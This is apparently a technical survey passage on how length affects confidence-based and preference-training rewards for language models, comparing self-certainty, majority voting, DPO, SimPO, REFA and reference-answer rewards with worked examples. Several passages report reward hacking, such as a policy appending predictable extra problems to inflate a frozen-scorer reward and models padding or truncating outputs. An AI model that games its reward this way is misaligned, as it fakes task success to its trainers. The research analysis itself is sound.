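With 16 rollouts, training on three of the four rewards ended with outputs near the maximum length, although outputs in the main results were short at step 100 under the same settings. Either the outputs shrank and later grew, or separate runs with identical settings produced short outputs in one case and long ones in the other. Either way, dividing by length meant that extra tokens no longer automatically lowered the reward, but outputs could still become too short or too long. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.005 made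 the overlong outputs short but did not restore their original length.

Certainty rewards didn't always beat random rewards. When Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit of 16,000 tokens, training on random rewards gave 15.2% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 14.5% for the best certainty reward and 18.5% for correctness. But Zhao and colleagues found that random rewards severely damaged their 3-billion-parameter model, so the effect of random rewards also depends on the model and settings.

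The one clear exception to the failures was Qwen3-4B, which reached 41.5% on LiveCodeBench when trained on self-certainty, against 34.6% with the correctness reward. Self-certainty kept its lead to the end of the 105-step run. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the model's greater capacity. Size can't be the whole explanation, because a 7-billion-parameter coding model collapsed in much the same way as the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

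### Self-certainty

Self-certainty is the most durable of the averaged rewards in some studies and the worst in others. At each position, it measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary to the model's next-token distribution. For a vocabulary of V tokens with probabilities p₁, …, p_V, this is

−log V − (1/V) × (log p₁ + … + log p_V),

and the reward is its average over the output. (Jin and colleagues print this expansion with its sign reversed.) The score depends on the whole distribution, regardless of which token the model samples. Every token in the vocabulary counts equally, so very unlikely tokens have a large influence.

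For a vocabulary of four tokens with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.17 nats and the self-certainty is 2.1. If the probabilities change to 0.97, 0.0299, 0.00005 and 0.00005, the entropy only falls to 0.14, but self-certainty more than doubles to 4.5, even though the top token is no more probable. A model can therefore raise its self-certainty by making already unlikely tokens even less likely, which has little effect on its log-probability.

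Intuitor is Zhao and colleagues' method of training on self-certainty. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-3B after one pass through 7,500 mathematics problems. CRUXEval tests reasoning about code.

| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
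| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Training on self-certainty nearly matched training on the correctness reward in mathematics and did better on code, although the training data contained no programming problems. It also produced longer responses. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, self-certainty training reduced repetitive nonsense and raised MATH500 accuracy from 9.0% to 53.0%. The KL penalty barely affected the mathematics results, but without it the larger model scored only 8.1% on LiveCodeBench.

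These runs used the current policy as the scorer. When Zhao and colleagues instead froze the scorer at the base model, the policy began exploiting the reward after about 100 updates by answering the question and then appending another problem with its solution. The added text was highly predictable, so it raised the average. Response length jumped and accuracy collapsed, while a matching run with an up-to-date scorer remained stable.

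Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer prevents this kind of exploitation, but their results with larger models suggest that it doesn't always. With the original settings, Qwen2.5-7B solved the given problem and then started on an unrelated one, and training made this worse even though the scorer was up to date. Training became stable after they simplified the system prompt, lowered the learning rate to 10⁻⁶ and increased the number of rollouts to 16. The 7B model then scored 75.0% on MATH500, matching the result of training with the correctness reward.

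Longer runs were less encouraging. In Jin and colleagues' 16-rollout experiment, which also used an up-to-date scorer, accuracy on LiveCodeBench under the self-certainty reward peaked at 15.2% around step 50 and fell to 9.3% by step 200, the lowest final accuracy in the table of follow-up runs. With self-certainty, He and colleagues saw only a slow decline within one pass through their data, but also smaller improvements than with other certainty rewards.

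### Averaging only the least certain tokens

*Back to Basics* (Li, Goncharova and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of ignoring easy tokens to training. Its method averages the log-probabilities at the roughly 20% of positions where the model is least certain, then exponentiates the result. Li and colleagues note that at most other positions, the top token often has a probability above 0.9.

Padding can still raise the average over the least certain fifth of tokens, because that fifth contains more tokens as the output grows. Suppose a 100-token response has 20 uncertain tokens at −1.5 nats each and 80 easy ones at −0.05. The average over the least certain fifth is −1.5. If the model appends 100 tokens at −0.01 each, the least certain fifth grows to 40 tokens and includes 20 of the original easy ones, so the average rises to −0.78. Scoring a fixed number of tokens would prevent this particular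 exploit, since the score would still be based on the same 20 uncertain tokens.

Li and colleagues avoid the problem by using the score in the opposite direction. They start from an ordinary correctness reward and change each advantage A to

A + α × (confidence in the prompt − confidence in the output).

A more confident output therefore gets a smaller advantage, and padding would reduce the model's reward. The aim is to preserve several correct lines of reasoning instead of reinforcing whichever one is already most probable. The adjustment applies only when a group contains both right and wrong answers.

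With α = 0.3, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B over six mathematics benchmarks rose to 43.3%, from 37.6% with GRPO alone. The chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct rose from 54.7% to 68.5%. Most of the improvement disappeared at α = 1, where the two figures were 39.0% and 56.2%. These results support penalising overconfidence alongside a correctness reward, but they are not evidence that a model could safely train on its selective confidence alone.

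### Majority voting

A majority-voting reward doesn't use token probabilities. The model answers each question several times, and every rollout that reaches the most common final answer earns 1 while the others earn 0. Being short or repetitive doesn't directly raise a rollout's reward. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, models trained with this reward did almost as well on mathematics as models trained with the correctness reward, and response length hardly changed.

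Errors can still reinforce themselves. In He and colleagues' experiments, majority voting at first matched or beat training on the true answers, but then the rollouts agreed more and more while accuracy fell. Once every rollout gives the same wrong answer, GRPO gets no signal from that question to correct the mistake. Runs with 32 rollouts collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for the whole pass.

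Collapse also depended on the amount of training data. During 600 steps of training, He and colleagues found no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but consistent collapse with 512 or more. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model's behaviour on those problems without changing its general behaviour much. Even when they chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was nearly always wrong, accuracy improved on separate contest problems.

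Majority voting may therefore suit a model that has to adapt to a small set of test questions. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, without their answers. The trained model's average accuracy reached 68.1%, whereas a majority vote over 1,024 attempts by the original model scored 50.8%.

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) extends the idea by grouping answers with the same meaning and rewarding each answer according to its group's probability. The paper warns that a model could exploit this by settling on a common wrong answer without careful reasoning, so it filters out questions on which the answers disagree too much or too little. Code is harder to handle because correct programs can look very different, which is why Jin and colleagues left majority voting out of their study.

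### Adding a correctness reward

A correctness reward encourages the model to retain reasoning that improves its answers, but the results depend on how it is combined with confidence. When Zhao and colleagues averaged the advantages from self-certainty and correctness, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 63.2% on MATH500, slightly below the 63.6% it scored with correctness alone.

*ConfClip* (2025) multiplies the correctness reward by the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the entire response, explicitly to avoid length bias. If wrong answers get zero reward, padding them doesn't help. But a more predictable right answer still gets a higher reward than a less predictable one. Suppose a group has four correct rollouts, three with a geometric mean of 0.74 and one with 0.82. A plain correctness reward would give GRPO no signal, because all four rewards would be equal. With the product,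 the advantages are −0.58 for the first three and +1.73 for the last, so confidence alone determines the update. Without a further safeguard, training on easy questions could still teach the model to pad.

Using the rewards one after the other has worked better in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues trained for one pass on self-certainty and another on correctness, and reached 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% after two passes on correctness. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) found that reinforcement learning after entropy minimisation improved results on four mathematics benchmarks, while the reverse order steadily lowered them. The experiment averaged results over 16 random seeds, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

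For code, training on certainty first brought no clear benefit. Jin and colleagues switched the reward from self-certainty to correctness after 50 steps and reached 15.1% on LiveCodeBench, about the same as the 15.4% from correctness alone. When they switched after 105 steps, responses were already below 1,000 tokens, and another 40 steps of correctness training brought accuracy only to 12.0%. Models first trained on low next-token entropy recovered better after a late switch, reaching 14.8%, and reached 15.1% after an early one.

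## Summing or averaging log-probabilities in preference training

Ranking outputs by summed log-probability, or rewarding a model for that sum, favours short outputs. Preference training can have the opposite effect. When researchers trained models to give preferred responses a higher summed log-probability than rejected ones, the models' outputs usually got longer. A long preferred response starts with a low sum, so training has to raise its probability a lot before its sum exceeds that of a short rejected response. Averaging over tokens removes this disadvantage, although outputs can still get longer or shorter for other reasons.

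### The DPO and SimPO losses

Each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, as judged by people or another model. Most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which y_w is preferred with probability σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where r is a reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If y_w's reward is higher by 2, for example, this probability is 88%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, so training raises the reward of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one.

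Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced r with the expression for the reward that an earlier section derived from the optimum of KL-penalised training. The constant Z cancels, so the DPO loss is

−log σ(β log[π(y_w)/p_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/p_ref(y_l)]).

DPO's implicit reward is thus β times a summed log-ratio. Each token contributes the policy's log-probability minus the reference model's.

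Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped the reference model and used the policy's average log-probability instead. Writing |y| for the number of tokens, the SimPO loss is

−log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l) − γ).

The target margin γ keeps the gradient large until the preferred response's score exceeds the other's by more than γ. Meng and colleagues wanted the training score to match the score that guides generation, which they take to be roughly the average log-probability. That is true of beam search with length normalisation, but ordinary sampling follows the sequence probability. They are right, though, that DPO's reward often disagrees with the average log-probability. After DPO training, almost half of the pairs that DPO's reward ordered correctly were in the wrong order by average log-probability.

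### One pair of unequal length

Suppose the preferred response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, and the reference model gives both an average log-probability of −0.50 per token. After some training, the policy's averages are −0.49 for the preferred response and −0.52 for the rejected one. The table compares DPO (β = 0.1) and SimPO (β = 2, γ = 1) with a loss that uses the summed log-probability and no reference model (β = 0.1, no target margin).

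| | Summed log-probability | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of preferred response, before β | −98 | +2.0 | −0.49 |
| Score of rejected response, before β | −52 | −2.0 | −0.52 |
| Reward margin, after β | −4.60 | +0.40 | +0.06 |
| Gradient weight per preferred token | 0.099 | 0.040 | 0.007 |
| Gradient weight per rejected token | 0.099 | 0.040 | 0.014 |

The gradient weight is how strongly the loss pushes a token's log-probability up or down. Weights are comparable only within a column, because the methods use different scales and learning rates. In DPO, the weight is β × σ(−margin) for every token of both responses, so the preferred response gets a total push of 8.0 and the rejected one 4.0, because the preferred response has twice as many tokens. In SimPO, the weight is (β/|y|) × σ(γ − margin), so both responses get the same total push of 1.44, and each token of the shorter response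 gets twice as much as each token of the longer one.

The margins also depend on length. If each token's log-probability rises by 0.01 nats, DPO's log-ratio rises by 2.0 for a 200-token response and by 1.0 for a 100-token response, while the per-token average rises by 0.01 for both. DPO can therefore produce a large margin on long responses by changing each token's log-probability very slightly.

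### Log-ratios need not fall with length

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) incorrectly extends the familiar argument about length to DPO. It says that standard DPO implicitly penalises verbosity, because longer sequences have lower log-probabilities and the loss can therefore favour shorter responses. The argument is correct for the first column of the table, but DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability. At the start of training the policy and the reference are identical, so every response has a log-ratio of exactly zero, whatever its length. After that, a token raises the log-ratio if the policy gives it more probability than the reference does, and lowers it if the policy gives it less.

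*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) claims the opposite, that the log-ratio tends to increase with length and so favours long responses. This holds only if the typical token has gained probability. If both responses are sampled from the reference model, each has an expected log-ratio of −KL(p_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. If they are sampled from the trained policy, it is KL(π ‖ p_ref), which is never negative. The sign of the expected log-ratio therefore depends on where the responses came from as well as on the training.

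Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) make the more cautious claim, in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, that the variance of the log-ratio grows with length. A long response can therefore have a large reward of either sign, which is a better reason for normalising DPO than either claim about direction.

### SimPO without length normalisation

Meng and colleagues tested the effect of averaging by removing it from SimPO. They trained two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. Mistral-Base had only basic instruction training, on public data, and its preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, an existing data set. Mistral-Instruct was an off-the-shelf chat model, trained on pairs of its own responses. Both benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, use GPT-4 Turbo to compare each response with a baseline, which is written by GPT-4 Turbo itself on AlpacaEval 2 and by an older GPT-4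 model on Arena-Hard. The AlpacaEval win rates include a statistical correction for length. Response lengths are comparable only within a benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | Win rate, average | Win rate, sum | Length, average | Length, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base, AlpacaEval 2 | 21.5% | 11.9% | 1,868 | 2,345 |
| Mistral-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 32.1% | 19.1% | 2,193 | 2,067 |
| Mistral-Base, Arena-Hard | 16.6% | 9.4% | 699 | 851 |
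| Mistral-Instruct, Arena-Hard | 21.0% | 16.3% | 539 | 679 |

Without length normalisation, win rates fell in all four cases. Outputs got 22% to 26% longer in three cases and 6% shorter in the fourth. Meng and colleagues found long, repetitive passages in the outputs. Removing the target margin instead lowered win rates less, to 16.8% and 30.9% on AlpacaEval.

The example pair helps explain why a score that favours short text produced long text. At the start of training, the summed rewards are −10 for the 200-token response and −5 for the 100-token one. If the long response is preferred, the margin is −5 and the pair has a weight of 0.993. If the short response is preferred, the margin is +5 and the weight is 0.007. The first kind of pair therefore has about 150 times the weight of the second, so training mostly raises the probability of long responses and lowers that of short ones. Reinforcement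 learning on the same sum has no preference labels, so the policy can increase its reward by writing less.

Measurements on held-out responses agree with this account. Meng and colleagues found a rank correlation between response length and average log-probability of 0.82 for the model trained on sums, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. SimPO's correlation was similar to the model's before preference training. When the preferred response was shorter, the model trained on sums gave the rejected response the higher average log-probability.

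Averaging didn't keep outputs at their original length, however. Mistral-Base's average response length on AlpacaEval 2 was 914 before preference training, 1,477 after DPO and 1,868 after SimPO. The Llama 3 chat model is the main one that fits Meng and colleagues' claim that SimPO doesn't significantly increase length compared with either the starting model or DPO. Its average fell from 1,920 to 1,883 with DPO and to 1,825 with SimPO.

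### Why outputs often get longer after DPO

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. Its answers were on average twice as long as those in the training data. In that data, the preferred responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. This length bias can explain why the model's answers grew longer, but hardly why they grew so much. Park and colleagues attribute the rest to extrapolation, in which the implicit reward becomes inaccurate on responses unlike any in the training data. Outputs were longest at small values of β, which let the policy move further from the reference.

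Another proposed cause is that DPO gives long responses larger gradients, which Meng and colleagues argue lets long sequences dominate training. But DPO pushes long rejected responses down harder as well as pushing long preferred ones up harder, so this can only amplify a bias that already exists in the pairs. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also attributes the problem to the optimisation itself, and reports outputs 10% to 40% shorter, with better performance, after reducing the influence of the extra length on the likelihood.

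Park and colleagues' remedy, R-DPO, adds α(|y_w| − |y_l|) to the margin inside the loss. This term is like the fixed bonus per token used in ranking, except that it discourages length. With α = 0.01, the example pair's margin rises from 0.40 to 1.40, and its weight falls from 0.40 to 0.20. If the shorter response had been preferred, with the same original margin, the weight would have risen to 0.65. R-DPO kept outputs much closer in length to the starting model's. At matched output lengths, its win rates were nearly 20% higher than plain DPO's for dialogue and nearly 15% higher for summaries.

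*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) instead compares equal numbers of tokens. The method randomly samples as many tokens from the longer response as the shorter one contains, then sums only their log-ratios. For the example pair, it would score about 100 of the 200 tokens in the preferred response, reducing the expected log-ratio from 2.0 to 1.0 and the margin from 0.40 to 0.30.

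Responses often get longer after DPO, but not always. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) compared a dozen preference methods from the same two starting models. The table gives Arena-Hard win rates and average response lengths in tokens. CPO trains on summed log-probabilities without a reference model, and also trains the model to imitate the preferred response.

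| Method | First model, basic instruction training | Second model, chat-trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% (1,254) | 37.6% (580) |
| DPO | 38.5% (921) | 54.0% (533) |
| R-DPO | 28.7% (731) | 55.0% (524) |
| SimPO | 47.0% (796) | 54.9% (505) |
| CPO | 36.0% (1,588) | 52.1% (631) |

DPO shortened both models' responses. The first model's may have become shorter because they were already long. CPO produced the longest responses in both columns, as the SimPO ablation would suggest. But SLiC-HF, which also uses summed log-probabilities together with imitation, cut the first model's responses to 556 tokens, so summing doesn't lengthen outputs under every loss. SimPO clearly outperformed DPO for the first model but led by only about one point for the second.

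### Malladi's argument for averaging

Models now label many preference data sets, and their labels often favour longer outputs. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the scores of reward models, which imitate human judgements, correlated strongly with length. In one of its question-answering experiments, reinforcement learning lengthened outputs from 100 tokens to 230, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained among outputs of similar length.

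Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, starts from this bias and derives an averaged loss in three steps:

1. Assume that the annotating model's reward is r_LM(y) = |y| × r*(y), where r* is the quality per token and is what training should maximise.
2. Represent r* by the trained policy's average log-probability, log π(y)/|y|.
3. Compare two responses by σ(r*(y₁) − r*(y₂)), and train the policy to make this as large as possible when y₁ is the labelled winner.

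The result is the SimPO loss with β = 1 and no target margin. By this argument, averaging helps when the annotator's reward grows in proportion to length and the extra length has no value. It could be harmful when people prefer longer answers because they contain more information.

The derivation has a small sign problem. An average log-probability is never positive, so multiplying it by length would give longer responses a lower reward. Adding a suitable constant to r* fixes this without changing the comparison, because the constant cancels.

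The third step has a more serious gap. Suppose two responses have the same quality, r* = 0.01 per token, and lengths of 100 and 200 tokens. The annotator's rewards are 1 and 2, so under the Bradley–Terry model the annotator prefers the longer response 73% of the time. To fit those labels under the averaged loss, the policy has to give the longer response an average log-probability 1 nat higher than the shorter one's. The labels still reflect the annotator's preference for length, and a policy that fits them perfectly will learn it. Malladi acknowledges working backwards from length normalisation, and says there is no reason to believe that r* obeys the Bradley–Terry model. The derivation motivates averaging but doesn't prove that it removes the bias.

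The infinity in the title refers to outputs that never end. A model can assign some of its probability to infinite strings, which no system can generate, and this leaves less probability for the outputs a user could see. The problem remains even if we consider only pairs of finite responses, because DPO's derivation relies on the constant Z, a sum over every possible response. Malladi points out that Z may not exist unless something limits the length of responses or makes the reward decay with length.

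How easily this happens depends on β. Suppose a reference model has a 1 in 200 chance of stopping at each token, and the reward grows by c for each token. Once c/β reaches about 0.005, Z is infinite and there is no optimal policy, since longer outputs are always better. With β = 0.1, a reward of 0.0005 per token is enough, and the annotator in the last example gives twenty times that. An averaged log-probability avoids the problem because it has an upper bound.

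### REFA's objection to averaging

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) argue in *REFA* that averaging replaces one length exploit with another. Their argument rests on a conjecture, the "Uncertainty Reduction with Sequence Length Assertion" (URSLA), that making a response longer lowers its average uncertainty per token, and so raises its average log-probability, for at least some coherent responses. If so, making such a response shorter lowers its average log-probability. Preference training lowers the scores of rejected responses, so a model could reduce the loss by shortening bad responses without learning what was wrong with them.

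There is good evidence for the correlation. Gupta and colleagues found it in UltraFeedback responses with two base models, and Meng and colleagues' figure of 0.34 for SimPO also supports it. However, a correlation across different responses doesn't establish that removing tokens from a particular response lowers its average. Under the marginal-token rule, the average falls only if the removed tokens were more predictable than the rest.

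When training uses a fixed data set, the policy can exploit length only indirectly, because it can't shorten the rejected responses. It can make them less probable by giving more probability to the end-of-sequence token partway through. Suppose the policy raises that token's probability from almost nothing to 1% at each position of a 100-token rejected response. The average log-probability falls by only 0.01 nats, but a newly sampled response of that kind has a 63% chance of ending early. This change would also lower DPO's summed log-ratio, so the risk isn't confined to averaged losses. Truncation could become a direct exploit when training repeatedly collects new responses from the policy.

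REFA's remedy acts on the end-of-sequence token. For each response, it adds to the loss

λ × P(end-of-sequence at position |y|) × max(0, target length − |y|),

where the target is the length of the longest response to the same prompt. The penalty is zero for the longest response and grows as a response gets shorter. Preferred responses get it as well as rejected ones, so it also discourages the model from stopping at the end of a good short answer.

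The method also differs from SimPO in that it compares a set of good responses with a set of bad ones, though it still scores each response by its average log-probability. The table compares the main version with SimPO on two models with basic instruction training.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base, SimPO | 21.5% | 20.8% | 16.6% |
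| Mistral-Base, REFA | 22.8% | 20.4% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3-Base, SimPO | 22.0% | 20.3% | 23.4% |
| Llama-3-Base, REFA | 25.6% | 23.1% | 25.4% |

SimPO did better than REFA on two of the three Mistral measures, although Gupta and colleagues write that REFA consistently beats every baseline. A version of REFA that also weights responses by their reward scores did better, reaching a length-controlled win rate of 24.6% with Mistral. After three rounds of training on newly generated responses, a Llama 3 chat model reached 52.2%, or 60.3% without length control. Most of these comparisons change several things at once, so they can't isolate the effect of the end-of-sequence penalty.

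A separate test on Mistral-Base varied only λ. Responses got longer as λ increased, and win rates were highest at a moderate λ of 0.00005. This is evidence that the penalty controls length and can improve quality, but it is weaker evidence for the truncation exploit, because a penalty on stopping would lengthen responses whether or not the model had been cutting them short. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, SimPO roughly doubled the length of Mistral-Base's responses.

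Gupta and colleagues also tried the opposite adjustment, which raises the probability of the end-of-sequence token where training responses end. This made outputs shorter, and performance peaked at a moderate setting. Another variant moved average length towards a chosen token budget, but quality fell somewhat when they enforced the budget too strictly.

### Length-normalised DPO in practice

Averaging doesn't require giving up the reference model. Length-normalised DPO divides each response's summed log-ratio by its number of tokens:

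−log σ((β/|y_w|) log[π(y_w)/p_ref(y_w)] − (β/|y_l|) log[π(y_l)/p_ref(y_l)]).

Length-normalised DPO is equivalent to SimPO with a separate target margin for each pair, set by the difference between the reference model's average log-probabilities for the two responses. Ahrabian and colleagues recommend considering it when drift from the starting model is a concern, since SimPO has no term to limit that drift.

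Anyone switching from sums to averages has to raise β. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) multiplies the original β by a typical response length, which it calculates by averaging the two lengths in each pair and taking the median over the training data. For the example pair, β goes from 0.1 to 15, and the margin is 15 × (0.01 + 0.02) = 0.45, close to the 0.40 under DPO. Leaving β at 0.1 would give a margin of 0.003.

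Ahrabian and colleagues compared DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO over a wide range of settings, training Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on one safety and helpfulness data set and testing it on another. At their best settings, the methods were almost equal in quality. The main advantage of averaging was that a less careful choice of settings did less harm. At the best settings, DPO's responses averaged 119.8 tokens; length-normalised DPO's were 16% shorter and SimPO's 23% shorter. These differences were smaller at other settings, and some length-normalised runs produced more very long responses than DPO did.

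Whether averaging improves DPO seems to depend on the data. Meng and colleagues found that it raised Mistral-Base's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 21.0%, but lowered Mistral-Instruct's from 26.8% to 21.7%. The preference data for Mistral-Base had a strong length bias, while the preferred and rejected responses for Mistral-Instruct had similar lengths. Comparing those lengths before training is therefore an easy way to judge whether normalisation is likely to help.

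More recent comparisons also show no general advantage for length normalisation. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), length-normalised DPO scored 0.4 to 1.6 points below plain DPO on the original AlpacaEval with three models. With an added regularising term, it scored higher than plain DPO for one of the three. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that plain DPO is still more common in production, and that normalisation reduces length exploitation but can make models worse at following instructions.

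Some developers do use the averaged version. The Allen Institute for AI chose it for Tülu 3, its 2024 family of open chat models. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used it to fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter model because the training data included 447 pairs about writing style that the model could otherwise have got right from length alone.

In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) used length-normalised DPO on a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model, after distillation from a larger model and before reinforcement learning. The preferred responses came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They set β to 5, which is equivalent to 0.001 in ordinary DPO when both responses are 5,000 tokens long.

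With a limit of about 64,000 tokens, the DPO stage raised scores on three of seven mathematics benchmarks, by up to 5.7 points, and lowered them on four, by up to 4.9. Prignano and colleagues say that averaging keeps the training signal from favouring shorter or longer responses, but they don't compare it with summing. There is weak evidence that responses grew longer anyway. Before the DPO stage, doubling the token limit raised the model's score on the 2025 AIME by 2.5 points, from 77.1% to 79.6%. Afterwards, it raised the score by 6.8 points, from 80.5% to 87.3%. A larger gain would be expected if more solutions were reaching the lower limit, but other evaluation settings also differed between the two limits.

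## Rewarding reasoning by the probability of a reference answer

A reference-answer reward scores a reasoning trace by the probability the model assigns to a known answer placed after the trace. The answer is fixed, but the model can still shorten the trace, and in some experiments traces shrank from hundreds of tokens to almost none. Dividing the score by the answer's length did not prevent this.

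### Why dividing by answer length doesn't protect the trace

All traces for a given prompt are followed by the same reference answer, so dividing the answer's summed log-probability by its length in tokens doesn't change how the traces rank. Suppose a 20-token answer has a summed log-probability of −8 after one trace and −12 after another. The averages are −0.4 and −0.6, which keep the same order. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks by the same factor, so the advantages are +1 and −1 either way. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls length normalisation redundant under GRPO.

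Several experiments in this section use RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) instead. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other traces in the group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so dividing the reward by the answer length T changes how much each training example counts. If the reward gaps between traces grow in proportion to answer length, a 400-token answer has 40 times the influence of a 10-token answer under the sum and the same influence under the average. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) describes the average as a different weighting of the examples.

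An extra token of reasoning therefore affects the reward only by making the reference answer more or less probable. Traces shrink when the shorter traces for a prompt tend to get higher rewards, and dividing all of those rewards by the same number can't change that.

### Six ways to score the same answer

The answer's t-th token has probability p_t, given the prompt, the trace and the earlier answer tokens. The product of these probabilities, P, is the sequence probability of the answer after the trace.

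The simplest reward is P itself, the probability that the model writes exactly the reference answer after that trace. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call this method VeriFree. On average, P equals the reward from sampling an answer and giving 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. If P is 0.3, the sampled reward is 1 about 30% of the time and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree always gives 0.3. Zhou and colleagues prove that the resulting gradient estimates vary no more than those from sampled answers. The equivalence requires a single correct string, so it fails if both "8/5" and "1.6" are right.

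Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, start with a different objective, the logarithm of the answer's average probability over all the traces the model might write. The gradient of this objective is hard to estimate without bias, but Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound on the objective, since the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. With one trace at a time, this bound leads to log P as the reward. Their method, JEPO, also has a multi-sample version that uses the logarithm of the average P over a group of G traces, which gives a tighter bound as G grows. To give credit to one trace, JEPO takes the group's value and subtracts the same quantity computed without that trace.

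RLPR, Yu and colleagues' method, uses the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities. *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the geometric mean of these probabilities and a weighted sum that gives more weight to tokens the model predicts poorly without a reasoning trace.

Training changes the traces and also directly raises the log-probability of each answer token. The third column of the table gives the weight on this direct effect. The last column assumes a 300-token answer with an average log-probability of −1.1 nats per token, which is about the average for the proofs discussed below.

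| Reward | Formula | Weight on answer token t | Value for the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability (VeriFree) | P | P | about 10⁻¹⁴³ |
| Summed log-probability | log P | 1 | −330 |
| Average log-probability | (log P) / T | 1/T | −1.1 |
| Geometric mean | P^(1/T) | P^(1/T) / T | 0.33 |
| Mean token probability (RLPR) | (p₁ + … + p_T) / T | p_t / T | at least 0.33 |
| Multi-sample JEPO | log[(P₁ + … + P_G) / G] | P_i / (P₁ + … + P_G) | about −330 |

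(RLPR itself leaves out the direct training on the answer.)

When the reference answer is long, its raw probability is close to zero for every trace, and so are the differences in reward between traces. RLOO doesn't rescale these differences, so it barely updates the model. GRPO would enlarge them by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and most of the credit would go to the highest-scoring trace, as with the raw-probability rewards in an earlier section.

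JEPO also gives most credit to the best trace. Suppose one trace in a group of four gives the answer a log-probability 10 nats higher than each of the others does. Under the summed log-probability with RLOO, the best trace has an advantage of +10 and the others have −3.3 each. Under JEPO the advantages are +8.6 and −0.29, so the weaker traces are penalised much less.

The next table shows scores for three traces with a three-token answer. The first two come from an example by Yu and colleagues, and the third is added here.

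| | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 |
| Raw probability | 0.006 | 0.032 | 0.070 |
| Summed log-probability | −5.07 | −3.46 | −2.66 |
| Average log-probability | −1.69 | −1.15 | −0.89 |
| Geometric mean | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| JEPO advantage | −0.35 | −0.06 | +0.64 |
| Mean token probability | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

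Every reward ranks C first except the mean token probability, which ranks it last. For a fixed answer, the first five rewards all increase with P, so they always rank the traces in the same order and differ only in the size of the gaps. The mean token probability can change the order because two likely tokens can offset one that the model would almost never produce.

Training directly on the answer is disputed. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a trace that counts 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. Under the summed log-probability, training still pushes the model to answer "6" with full weight, which may teach it to ignore its own reasoning. VeriFree weights this training by P, so such a trace has little effect. Multi-sample JEPO also avoids much of this problem, because it weights each trace by its share of the group's total probability, which is 6%, 29% and 65% for the traces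 in the table.

The one real effect dividing by T can have here is to weaken the answer training relative to the trace training. This happens if GRPO standardises the trace rewards but the answer training keeps its original scale. It changes how fast the model learns to predict the answer, but still gives no reward for a longer trace.

### Product or mean?

VeriFree works well when answers are short. Zhou and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, rose from 33.3% to 46.9%, compared with 47.0% when a separate model checked the answers. Average output length also rose, from 618 tokens to 856 with VeriFree and 875 with the checking model. VeriFree's raw probability reward did not cause the length collapse seen when models used raw probability to score their own outputs.

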